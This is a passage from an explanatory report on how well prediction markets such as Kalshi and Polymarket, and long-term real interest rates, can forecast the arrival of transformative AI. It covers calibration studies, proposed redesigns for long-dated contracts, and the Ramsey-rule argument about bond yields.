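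Their model also fails to explain the most extreme prices. If money earns 5% elsewhere, nobody should trade a contract that expires in a year at above 95 cents or below 5 cents, yet people did. Page and Clemen suspect that these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence what others thought of the event. Careful investors may therefore be the first to leave the market for a long-dated contract, so that people with other motives set its price.

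Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, found that the Iowa markets usually came closer than polls to US election results, and that this advantage held at longer horizons. This seems more favourable to long-range prices, but polls taken months before an election are fairly easy to beat. The study also used contracts on each candidate's share of the vote, which is rarely far from 50% in a presidential election, so a pull towards 50% does little to reduce accuracy.

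### What newer data from Kalshi and Polymarket show

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used a far larger sample of 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le measured calibration with a slope. If prices don't lean towards "yes" or "no" overall, the true odds equal the odds implied by the price, raised to the power of the slope. A slope of 1 means prices match outcomes, a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

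These are Le's slopes for Kalshi:

| Subject | Under 1 hour left | 24–48 hours | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

A slope of 1.73 makes a big difference to the estimated chance of an unlikely event. A price of 10 cents implies odds of 1 to 9. Raising those odds to the power of 1.73 gives about 1 to 45, so a political contract priced at 10 cents with more than a month left would have only a 2% chance of paying out.

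Compression tends to be greater further from the event. Le's slopes, averaged across subjects and trade sizes, rise from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month. But the pattern varies widely by subject. Sports prices are close to right in the last few weeks before an event, but further out the slope jumps to 1.74, while entertainment prices show no compression beyond a month. Political prices are compressed at nearly every horizon. Political prices on Polymarket are compressed too, with an average slope of 1.45, compared with 1.06 for both sports and crypto.

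Opportunity cost can't explain the political figures. In Le's example, a political contract priced at 70 cents one week before it resolves has about an 83% chance of paying out. A buyer would expect to make 19% in a week, and no ordinary investment offers that. Large trades didn't correct the mispricing. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single contracts. This counts against the theory that a few well-funded traders correct everyone else's mistakes, although the result was not robust on Polymarket.

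These slopes are less precise than they would be if the trades were independent, because thousands of trades may depend on a single election. After allowing for this, Le found that about half of the variation between slopes was noise. The slopes also cannot be used to correct the prices of AGI contracts, because Le's comparison left out a miscellaneous category on Polymarket that includes technology launches.

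### Tied-up money, missing information and a taste for long shots

Opportunity cost is one of several possible reasons for a pull towards 50 cents. Another is that some people like long shots, perhaps because they enjoy a small chance of a large win or overestimate small probabilities, as research on racetrack betting suggests. This would make cheap contracts overpriced whether they pay tomorrow or in ten years. Opportunity cost would also discourage other traders from correcting the price, because they would have to lock up most of a dollar to win a few cents.

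The role of missing information is less clear. Traders usually know less about distant events, and Maresca suggests that much of the apparent mispricing may be legitimate uncertainty. But a lack of information doesn't by itself make prices badly calibrated. If traders know only that events of a certain kind happen 20% of the time, they should price each contract at 20 cents. The forecasts would be vague, but about 20% of the contracts should still pay out, rather than 15%.

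For prices to be less reliable for distant events, people or markets have to handle the uncertainty badly. Page and Clemen cite psychological evidence that people start by giving each listed outcome an equal chance and then adjust too little, which for a yes-or-no question means starting at 50%. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) shows that a market can underreact even if its traders don't. The traders in its model start with different opinions and have limited money. Good news raises the price, so the optimists' money buys fewer contracts, and the price doesn't rise as far as the news justifies. The effect is larger when opinions differ more. This could help explain prices in political markets, and people disagree at least as much about AGI.

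Mispricing over minutes or hours helps separate these causes, because tying up money for so short a time has almost no opportunity cost. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) covers 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and hockey games. Prices were accurate in the middle of games but heavily compressed in the last ten minutes. Hockey contracts that cost between 10 and 40 cents then almost never paid out. Moshrefi attributes this to people with losing bets overpaying for the other side as insurance.

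A simpler explanation may be that Moshrefi counts backwards from the end of the game. A hockey game goes into overtime if the trailing team equalises, so games that turn out to be within ten minutes of the end are disproportionately games without a comeback, which traders couldn't have known at the time. A forum discussion, *look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city*, describes a related mistake. Suppose a market on a coin toss stands at 50% before the toss and at 100% or 0% for the same length of time afterwards. Its average price is 75% if the coin lands heads and 25% if it lands tails, so the averages look too close to 50% even though every price was right. Page and Clemen, and also Le, avoid this averaging mistake by comparing the price of each trade with the outcome.

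*Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examined 8.5 million trades on daily maximum temperatures in ten cities and found errors in the other direction. Two days ahead, long shots were overpriced by about one point. Six hours before the day's peak, however, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points, which suggests that traders became overconfident as forecasts became more certain. Le's low slopes for weather on Kalshi are consistent with this.

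So tied-up money is clearly not the only cause of mispricing. Whether it is the main cause for long contracts remains open, because opportunity cost rises and information gets scarcer together as the payment date gets further away. Sports prices more than a month ahead fit either explanation. A better test would compare similar contracts with and without interest on the money staked. Kalshi began paying interest in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, but Maresca noted in February 2026 that no contract longer than a year and a half had yet both opened and resolved under those rules. Maresca's simulation, which held information constant, produced a much smaller bias than the theory predicts.

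There is theory about contracts lasting ten years or more, but almost no data. Page and Clemen's longest market lasted less than two years. Le's longest category is "over one month", and the records begin in July 2021 for Kalshi and March 2023 for Polymarket, so none of the resolved contracts has five years of trading. Extrapolation doesn't help much. Maresca extended Page and Clemen's fitted curve to two years and got errors of more than 30 points for events with a 5% or 95% chance, which is hard to believe.

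Some longer contracts exist. The brokerage Interactive Brokers has offered one on whether the average global temperature in 2035 will be more than 1.59°C above the 20th-century average, at a price of 3 cents. Its outcome alone will reveal little about whether that price was right. To check that ten-year contracts at 3 cents pay out about 3% of the time, researchers would need hundreds of them, on events that don't all depend on the same thing.

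## Can prediction markets be redesigned for events decades away?

An exchange can deal with the problem of tied-up money by paying traders to wait or by letting them collect before the event. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay some traders to wait. Most designs that pay out early are still only proposals.

### Interest on open positions

On 10 October 2024, Kalshi began paying 4.05% annual interest on cash and open positions. In December 2026 the rate was 3.5%, according to Kalshi's help page. Only users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250 qualify. Kalshi calculates the interest daily from the last traded price of their holdings.

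Polymarket has paid 4% interest on selected contracts since September 2025. In March 2026, it listed 13 eligible events, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, so traders in its contract on OpenAI and AGI were earning no interest. Polymarket pays the interest from its own treasury and reserves the right to cap the total, so it may be reluctant to extend the offer to contracts lasting decades.

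The earlier ten-year contract on a 5% event can trade anywhere between 3 and 42 cents if money earns 5% a year elsewhere. If the exchange pays 3.5% annual interest, a trader who spends the interest on more of the same contract ends up with 1.41 contracts for each one she bought (1.035^10), whatever happens to the price in the meantime. The range shrinks to between 4 and 18 cents. But if she could earn 10% a year in shares, the range is still 3 to 48 cents, compared with 2 to 63 without interest.

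Real prices offer some evidence that traders want a return for locking up their money. Polymarket had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months "no" cost about 96 cents. A buyer of "no" would have made 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year, which is about what a savings account pays, so the price probably doesn't mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

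*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) estimates how much Polymarket traders discount a delayed payment. It uses contracts in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and did not fall sharply later. These near-certain contracts were cheaper the further they were from paying out, and correcting for the estimated discount removed 48–88% of that pattern. A comparison with Kalshi was consistent with interest reducing the discount. However, leaving out contracts whose prices later fell sharply makes the rest look safer than they did at the time. Some of the discount may have been ordinary doubt about the outcome, which the paper acknowledges would inflate its estimates.

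The correction is also hard to apply to AGI contracts. It treats the price as the probability multiplied by a discount, but this can't be true of both "yes" and "no", because Polymarket will exchange one of each for a dollar at any time. If one is too cheap, the other must be too expensive. It is fairly clear which side is too cheap when "no" costs 96 cents, but not when "yes" costs 40 cents.

Polymarket can also release some of the money tied up in questions with several mutually exclusive outcomes. Suppose a question asks whether AGI will arrive before 2030, in the 2030s or later. Someone who holds one "no" share on each of the first two periods will get $1 if AGI arrives in either period and $2 if it doesn't. She is sure of at least $1, so the exchange can give her that dollar now, along with a "yes" share on the third outcome. Gebele and Matthes found smaller discounts where traders could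 do this. This option doesn't help someone who has bet against only one period, since she could still lose everything.

### A simulated test of interest

Because no long contract had yet opened and resolved with interest, Maresca tested the policy on simulated traders, played by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Each market had ten traders with $10,000 each. The traders didn't know the event's true probability, which was 5% or 95%, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability. After ten rounds of trading, they divided their remaining cash between a safe asset and a risky one modelled on the US stock market. The event was either four days or two years away, and the market paid either 4% annual interest or none. Maresca ran 100 markets for each of the four combinations.

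| Final round | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pricing error (points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 75% | 17% | 74% | 62% |
| Gap between best offers to buy and sell (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Moving the event from four days to two years away added 0.72 points to the average error, and paying interest removed about 83% of that increase. The 83% is imprecise because the statistical test behind it (p = 0.022) is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1 points. Interest had a much clearer effect on participation, raising the share of wealth in contracts from 17% to 62%. Maresca argues that this may matter more than the gain in accuracy, because markets with more money in them are harder to manipulate. But interest did not significantly narrow the final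 gap between offers to buy and sell, so trading in the two-year markets remained relatively expensive.

Language models may trade differently from people. Maresca cites research in which they priced assets more rationally than human traders did, and argues that this makes the test cleaner, because avoiding a poor return is rational. That argument is reasonable for opportunity cost, but real prices also reflect a taste for long shots and other habits that the models may lack. Maresca also removed cautious model traders after pilot runs because they rarely entered the market. Real markets can't remove cautious people, and their absence from long contracts is part of the problem that paying interest is meant to solve.

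Two years is also short for this purpose. After two years, money in shares growing at 10% a year is worth only 12% more than money earning 4% interest. After 30 years, it is worth more than five times as much. An interest rate that is nearly high enough for a two-year contract could therefore be far too low for a contract on whether transformative AI will arrive by 2056.

### Stakes held in index funds

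An exchange could avoid this growing gap by holding stakes in shares instead of dollars. In *janpro's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, janpro proposed using an index fund, such as one that tracks the S&P 500, as the currency of a prediction market. Winners would receive fund shares, so betting would not mean giving up the stock market's return. Matching that return is a demanding standard for long bets. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern applied it to Long Bets, a site for real-money bets on the distant future, and judged the site dysfunctional as a prediction market.

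The difficulty, which the LessWrong thread also raises, is that the event may affect the fund's value. Suppose a contract pays one fund share if transformative AI arrives by 2040, and everyone puts the chance at 20%. A fund share will be worth $200 if the AI arrives and $100 if it doesn't. To traders who care only about expected dollars, "yes" is worth 0.2 × $200 = $40 and "no" is worth 0.8 × $100 = $80. Together they make up one fund share, so "yes" costs 40/120, or a third of a share. Someone who reads this price as a probability will think the chance is 33%. If AI would instead halve the fund's value to $50, the price would be 11% of a share.

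This distortion can cancel the one that arises when AI changes what a dollar is worth to traders. Suppose AI doubles their wealth along with the fund, and a dollar is then worth half as much to them. "Yes" is worth 0.2 × $200 × 0.5 = $20, so the price is 20/100, which equals the probability. The two effects always cancel for traders with log utility who keep all their wealth in the fund.

Most people aren't in that position, because they depend on wages, which AI could reduce while raising share prices. If AI doubled the fund's value and made a dollar worth twice as much to traders who had lost their jobs, the same 20% chance would sell for half a fund share. An index-fund contract removes much of the opportunity cost, but interpreting its price requires knowing how AI would affect both share prices and traders.

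Traders could also keep an investment and borrow against it to place their bets, as Shabashev (2025) describes for Bitcoin holders in *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*. Someone who borrows the maximum, about 72% of the Bitcoin's value, faces a forced sale if its price falls by 12–13%. Borrowing less lowers this risk, but over ten years a volatile asset has many chances to fall far enough, and the bettor still pays interest on the loan.

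### Chains of short contracts

An exchange could replace a ten-year contract with a chain of ten one-year contracts. After a year, the first pays the second's price that day. A year later, the second pays the third's price, and so on until the tenth, which pays a dollar if the event has happened. Nobody has to tie up money for more than a year, and a trader who is right before everyone else can collect as soon as the next contract's price reflects their view.

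However, an error in the price of one contract also distorts the prices of the contracts before it. Suppose again that everyone puts the event at 5%, money earns 5% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest. With a year left, betting against the event is worthwhile only if the price is above 9.5 cents, so the tenth contract could stay at 9.5 cents. Traders in the ninth would then expect a payout of 9.5 cents instead of 5, and betting against that contract would be worthwhile only above 13.8 cents. The limit is 17.9 cents for the eighth contract and 42 cents for the first, the same as for a single ten-year contract.

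The limit is the same because a trader who thinks 42 cents is absurdly high makes money only if next year's price is lower, and next year's traders will have little more reason to correct it than she does. Interest helps as much as it does with a single contract. At 3.5%, it lowers the upper limit for the first contract in the chain to 18 cents.

This is the worst case. If each link instead added an independent random error of about 3 points, the errors would partly cancel, totalling roughly 9 points over ten links. Errors in the same direction, such as those from a preference for long shots, would keep adding up.

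A chain also gives people a reason to manipulate the price that settles each contract. Someone with a large holding in the first contract could buy the second on settlement day to raise its price and therefore her payout. In a market as thin as Polymarket's AGI contract, this could be cheap. Settling each contract at the average price over several weeks would make manipulation more expensive.

### Markets that settle without an outcome

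With a chain, someone must still decide in the end whether the event happened. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays participants according to the final forecast, without checking the outcome.

Participants give their probabilities one at a time, and each can see all the earlier ones. After every forecast, there is a small chance that the market ends. The last few participants get a flat fee, and everyone else gets a score for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, with the final forecast standing in for the truth. If the previous forecast was p, a participant's own is q and the final one is r, her score is

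r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A participant who raises the forecast from 20% to 30% scores 0.08 if the final forecast is 40% and −0.03 if it is 20%.

The last participant's forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because she has seen everyone else's forecast and has information of her own. An earlier participant might try to mislead her, but a false forecast has little effect on the final one if enough people with independent information come in between. The paper proves that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. In another equilibrium, everyone gives the same number regardless of what they believe, but they then score zero, less than they would expect from honesty.

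The proof assumes that participants would agree if they had the same information, and that each person's information is independent of everyone else's once the outcome is given. Neither assumption suits transformative AI. Economists and AI researchers who have read the same papers still disagree about how fast AI could make an economy grow. Forecasters also rely on the same benchmark results and company statements, so later participants may repeat an earlier mistake instead of correcting it. Everyone could easily copy a well-known number, such as the Metaculus median.

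*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, calling a market settled on its own prices "a bubble without a fundamental value". It describes a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications were taking too long, so the researchers paid traders based on final prices. The market turned out to be right on 75% of the findings, but the paper notes that this is not evidence for self-settling markets, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

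### Contracts on nearer events

Exchanges can avoid long waits by offering contracts on events that should happen on the way to transformative AI. Some contracts of this kind already trade. Pew Research Center (2026) studied Polymarket's users through ten of the site's questions, one of which was which company would have the best AI model at the end of April. Questions like this provide little evidence about timing, because some company will have the best model even if progress stops.

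Contracts on whether AI companies' revenue will pass a fixed level, or whether a model will reach a given benchmark score, are more useful. Kalshi has also launched contracts on the future price of computing on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, according to Quantcha's *The Options Story for Prediction Markets Just Snapped Into Focus*. These give an expected price for each of several dates. They are harder to interpret as forecasts of AI progress, because computing could become expensive through either high demand for AI or slow chip production.

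Contracts on near-term indicators, such as AI revenue, resolve often enough for researchers to check their calibration. The weak point is the inference from the indicator to transformative AI, because forecasters can disagree about how strongly the two are linked. Suppose the price of a contract implies a 30% chance that AI revenue will pass some high level by 2029. One forecaster thinks transformative AI by 2045 is 50% likely if it does and 20% likely if it doesn't, so her overall forecast is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29%. If the implied chance rises to 60%, her forecast rises to 38%. Another forecaster, who thinks revenue matters less, puts the two likelihoods at 30% and 25%, so the same price change moves his forecast only from 26.5% to 28%.

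The market gives a probability for the indicator, but these forecasters disagree about what the indicator means, and no contract that pays out by 2029 can settle that disagreement.

### Definitions that age

A contract written today has to describe an event that may look quite different when it arrives. Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI depends partly on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but a system could transform the economy without ever being tested on the game. The Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on OpenAI have a different weakness over long periods, because OpenAI may merge, change its name or stop using the term AGI.

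Looser wording can still apply after such changes, but it leaves more room for dispute. Polymarket's reference to "a consensus of credible reporting" would probably still make sense in 2046, but traders would have to guess what journalists will mean by AGI then, and their guesses would affect today's price.

### Contracts on death and war

In January 2026, Kalshi listed a contract called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?". US and Israeli airstrikes killed Khamenei, Iran's leader, on 28 February, and many holders of "yes" expected a dollar per contract. But under the terms quoted by InGame, if he left office solely because he died, Kalshi would settle the contract at the last price before his death. Kalshi did so and refunded its fees. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said, "We don't list markets directly tied to death", according to Michigan Public (2026).

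A proposed class action claimed that Kalshi had not adequately disclosed this clause before the news spread (*Kalshi Sued Over Death Carveout in Iran Leader Prediction Market*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Within days of the strikes, Kalshi asked to add the practice to its general rulebook (*Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, DeFi Rate).

The clause can push the price well below the probability that Khamenei would leave office before the deadline. Suppose traders saw a 10% chance that he would leave alive by then and a 20% chance that he would die in office. Someone who read only the contract's title would expect a price of 30 cents. But if he dies, the contract pays only its own earlier price, p, so p = 0.10 + 0.20 × p, which gives 12.5 cents. Death is twice as likely as leaving alive in this example, but it adds only 2.5 cents to the price.

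The same would happen with a contract that used Chow and colleagues' definition of transformative AI, under which either explosive growth or human extinction counts. If traders put the chance of explosive growth at 10% and of extinction at 5%, a contract with Kalshi's clause would cost 10.5 cents instead of 15. Nobody would be left to collect after extinction anyway, but if a contract depended on deaths, the clause would also exclude disasters that most people survive.

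The law may exclude some AI contracts. On 4 December 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges in the United States, approved a rule that will limit contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The rule sets out how the agency decides whether such contracts are against the public interest. Contracts on economic growth or an OpenAI announcement seem likely to be allowed, but one on whether autonomous weapons will start a war might not be. The rule may not last, since Senator Adam Schiff plans to push Congress to overturn it, though the repeal would have to survive a presidential veto, according to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting on sports*.

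### Whether the exchange will still exist

Intrade, which supplied much of the best data on long contracts, closed in 2013. A trader who buys a contract for 2046 has to consider the chance that Kalshi or Polymarket will close before then. If an exchange had a 3% chance each year of closing without returning its customers' money, the chance of losing the stake would be 26% over ten years and 60% over 30. This risk alone would cancel nearly all of Kalshi's 3.5% interest. Holding customers' money separately from the company's would protect the stake, but if the exchange closed, someone else would still have to settle the contract.

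The exchanges, especially Kalshi, also depend on sports betting. Several US states say sports contracts are illegal gambling, while the federal government says they fall under the CFTC's jurisdiction. The Block reports that a federal appeals court sided with Nevada, that other courts have taken different approaches, and that the Supreme Court may take up the question. If the states win, Kalshi could lose most of the business it needs to stay open until contracts on transformative AI pay out.

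## Do long-term interest rates rule out transformative AI soon?

The US government sells bonds that mature in 30 years, and it is more likely than a betting exchange to still be around to pay. Buyers earn a return while they wait, and nobody has to rule on whether AGI has arrived. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds in January 2023. In a post that month, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates would have been far higher if those investors had expected transformative AI within the next few decades.

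### Why both riches and extinction raise rates

Someone who spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $65,000 next year will value an extra dollar less next year than she does now, so she has little reason to save and some reason to borrow. If everyone expects to get richer this fast, nearly everyone wants to borrow, and the interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

Someone who thinks humanity may die out next year also has less reason to save, because she might never get to spend the money. Hope and fear about AI therefore both push interest rates up, although they can push share prices in opposite directions. The argument's main strength is that we don't need to know whether investors expect AI to go well or badly, or which company they expect to build it.

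The Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics, turns this reasoning into a formula. Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in the first term, but it is clearer to give it a term of its own:

r = ρ + δ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future merely because it comes later. The annual probability of extinction is δ, and the annual growth of consumption per person is g. Finally, σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much if σ is 1, and a quarter as much if σ is 2.

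With the post's values of 1% for ρ and 1 for σ, the rule gives these rates:

| Expectation | ρ + δ + σg | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk of extinction | 1 + 0 + 2 | 3% |
| 30% growth, no risk of extinction | 1 + 0 + 30 | 31% |
| 2% growth, 2% annual risk of extinction | 1 + 2 + 2 | 5% |

Real rates in the post's data never went above 5%, so a rate of 31% would be easy to notice. Extinction risk affects rates much less. A 2% annual risk adds up to a 45% chance of extinction within 30 years but raises the interest rate by only two percentage points.

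Nobody expects 30% growth with certainty, so Chow and colleagues also built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. Until it arrives, the economy grows at 1.8% a year. If it arrives, it has a 15% chance of causing extinction and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. For their baseline, they smoothed a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra to a 2% annual chance of arrival until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052.

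| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (baseline) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The baseline gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never arrives. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" arrival within ten years and did not put particularly high odds on it within 30 to 50 years.

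The model's predicted interest rate barely depends on whether AI goes well. It rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance of extinction, given that AI arrives, goes from zero to 100%, because very fast growth makes a dollar in the distant future almost as worthless as extinction does. If transformative AI arrives in ten years and consumption then grows by 30% a year for 20 years, it ends up 190 times as high. With σ at 1, an extra dollar is then worth 1/190 of what it would otherwise have been.

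### Do real rates follow growth in practice?

Most research on this question takes the yields on ordinary bonds and subtracts an estimate of expected inflation, often based on past inflation. Estimates based on past inflation can be badly wrong. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. In the paper that followed their post, Chow and colleagues avoided this problem by using inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are already real. Their data start in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States.

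Higher real yields in these countries tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In the best linear fit to the ten-year data, an extra percentage point of yield goes with roughly an extra point of annual growth. The ten-year US yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponds to growth of 2.6% a year, and the British yield of −0.2% corresponds to 0.7%.

This pattern rests on less independent data than the number of points on the graphs suggests. For the 20-year horizon, the US observations can only start between 1999 and 2002, so they all cover almost the same two decades. Growth in the four countries also tends to move together. In addition, populations were ageing and growing more slowly, which could have lowered both economic growth and real rates without either causing the other.

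The paper's second test uses surveys of professional forecasters' expectations for growth and inflation over the next ten years in 89 countries. Chow and colleagues used these to calculate real rates for countries without inflation-linked bonds, by subtracting expected inflation and an estimate of each government's default risk from ordinary bond yields. The table shows the rise in the ten-year real rate associated with one extra percentage point of expected GDP growth.

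| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.89 |

Chow and colleagues trust the comparisons of changes more, because errors in measuring the level of real rates partly cancel out. The average effect in those comparisons, including similar results for expected consumption, is 0.53 points, about half of what the Ramsey rule implies when σ is 1. Even then, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points. The lower figure matters more for milder scenarios, because a rise from 2% to 5% would add only 1.6 points.

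Changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The tests also left out cases where expected growth or real rates moved sharply between surveys, although the effects stay positive and mostly significant when those cases are included. A bigger problem is that no forecaster in these surveys expected growth anywhere near 30%, so the data can't show whether the relationship holds at that level.

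These correlations also don't establish that higher expected growth causes higher rates. Chow and colleagues set out to test this with patents. News of valuable patents should make people expect faster growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, so a rise in rates after such news would be better evidence of cause and effect. In the November 2023 draft, they say that announcements of new patents raise both future growth and real interest rates, but the section ends with the words "In progress" and gives no results. Andrews and Farboodi describe the evidence in the June 2026 version as a positive correlation across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. They contrast it with earlier studies, some using shorter-term rates, that found a modest or even negative relationship. Short-term rates can give the opposite result because a central bank that raises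 them slows the economy for a year or two.

There is even less evidence on extinction, because nobody has a reliable record of how that risk has changed. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of how people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't measure what happens to interest rates when everyone faces the same risk. The Cold War might have been a closer comparison, but the post reports that people who feared nuclear war saved less, while the paper reports that most studies found they saved more.

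The direction of the effect also depends on how bad the disaster is. People who expect a war or a depression that they will survive have a reason to save more, which lowers real rates. Fear of losing a job to AI may therefore push rates down, while fear that AI will kill everyone pushes them up.

### Where real yields stand

The 30-year real yield rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022. It was still 1.6% on 10 May 2023, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). The paper also used low rates as evidence against early AGI, describing the one-year real rate, then 1.2%, as "utterly at odds" with AGI being developed within 20 years. But the 30-year yield is the relevant one, because a one-year rate depends on what people expect over the coming year and so provides very little evidence about 2043.

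In a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year yield had reached 2.75% by 31 March 2026. He said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but within historical norms and nothing like what we would see if markets shared the expectations common in San Francisco.

He thinks interest rates count against growth of 10% or 30% in the near future, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in them. He also considers it plausible that AI companies will produce a boom like the one in the late 1990s, and that growth will accelerate much more in the long run.

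The increase in long-term interest rates of more than a percentage point since the end of 2022 could in principle reflect growing belief in transformative AI. Halperin thinks the rise since the pandemic is probably due to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He thinks borrowing by AI companies is probably adding to it, citing a Meta bond of about $27 billion. Such borrowing raises interest rates even if the data centres it pays for never make a profit and the bond buyers don't believe in transformative AI.

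The rise extends to other countries and to long-term rates. Rachel (2025) notes that after three decades of decline, long-term real rates rose sharply following the post-pandemic inflation, often by as much as the rates that central banks set. This suggests that investors expect higher rates to last. Government deficits are another common explanation, since a government that borrows more competes for the same savings. But Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Stephen Miran, as a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued that another fiscal policy, higher tariffs, was putting strong downward pressure on the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed.

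Many estimates of the US natural rate of interest have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Rudebusch (*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, 2026) tested the main explanations by looking at how markets moved around fiscal, AI and monetary policy news, and found that none of the three explained the increase. This is evidence against the view that the rise reflects growing expectations of transformative AI, but it isn't conclusive, because a study of news days can miss investors who change their minds gradually.

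Inflation-linked yields also include compensation unrelated to growth forecasts. Investors want extra yield for uncertainty about future real rates and for holding bonds that are harder to sell than ordinary government debt. The yield changes if either of these does.

### How much would a chance of transformative AI move the yield?

We can use the equation that economists use to price bonds to calculate roughly how large a signal to look for. The result is not an estimate from market data.

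Suppose a bond that pays one dollar in 30 years would cost 55 cents if transformative AI were impossible, which is a yield of 2%. Now suppose investors see a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive before then and make the dollar worthless to them, because they will be either dead or so rich that it makes no difference. They will pay only 80% of the earlier price, or 44 cents, which raises the yield to about 2.75%.

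In general, if p is the chance that transformative AI arrives before a bond pays out in T years, the yield rises by

−ln(1 − p) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives the following increases, in percentage points:

| Chance of arrival before the bond pays | 10-year bond | 20-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 1.12 | 0.74 |
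| 50% | 6.93 | 3.47 | 2.31 |

The effect on a 30-year bond is small because the yield spreads a single possible loss over 30 years. A 10% chance of losing everything by 2056 works out to about 0.35% a year, so an investor needs only about 0.35 percentage points of extra annual return to make up for it.

The formula gives nearly the same result as the model in the post. The post's baseline amounts to a 63% chance of transformative AI by 2052, for which the formula gives a rise of 3.3 points and the model gives about 3.1. The formula's figure is slightly higher because it treats a dollar as worthless after AI arrives, while in the model a dollar keeps a little of its value if AI goes well and arrives late.

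These figures are upper limits, assuming that investors agree on the chance, expect to be paid in full if AI doesn't arrive, and have no other reason to change what they think of the future. If a dollar would keep half its value after AI arrives, a 20% chance raises the 30-year yield by 0.35 percentage points instead of 0.74. And if AI might leave some investors poorer, the effect could disappear. Suppose σ is 1, and investors see a 10% chance that AI will make them ten times richer and a 10% chance that it will leave them half as rich. A dollar is worth a tenth as much in the first case and twice as much in the second, so its average value is 0.8 + 0.01 + 0.2 = 1.01, and the yield doesn't rise. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by Maresca in which AI speeds up growth from 2% to 11% while interest rates fall.

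The limit doesn't apply if AI also changes what investors expect in futures where it isn't transformative. With σ at 1, one extra percentage point of growth every year would raise the yield by one point. A 26% chance of transformative AI would have the same effect. A one-point rise in yields could therefore mean that investors expect AI to be a useful technology like the internet, or that they see about a one-in-four chance of it ending the world or making everyone very rich.

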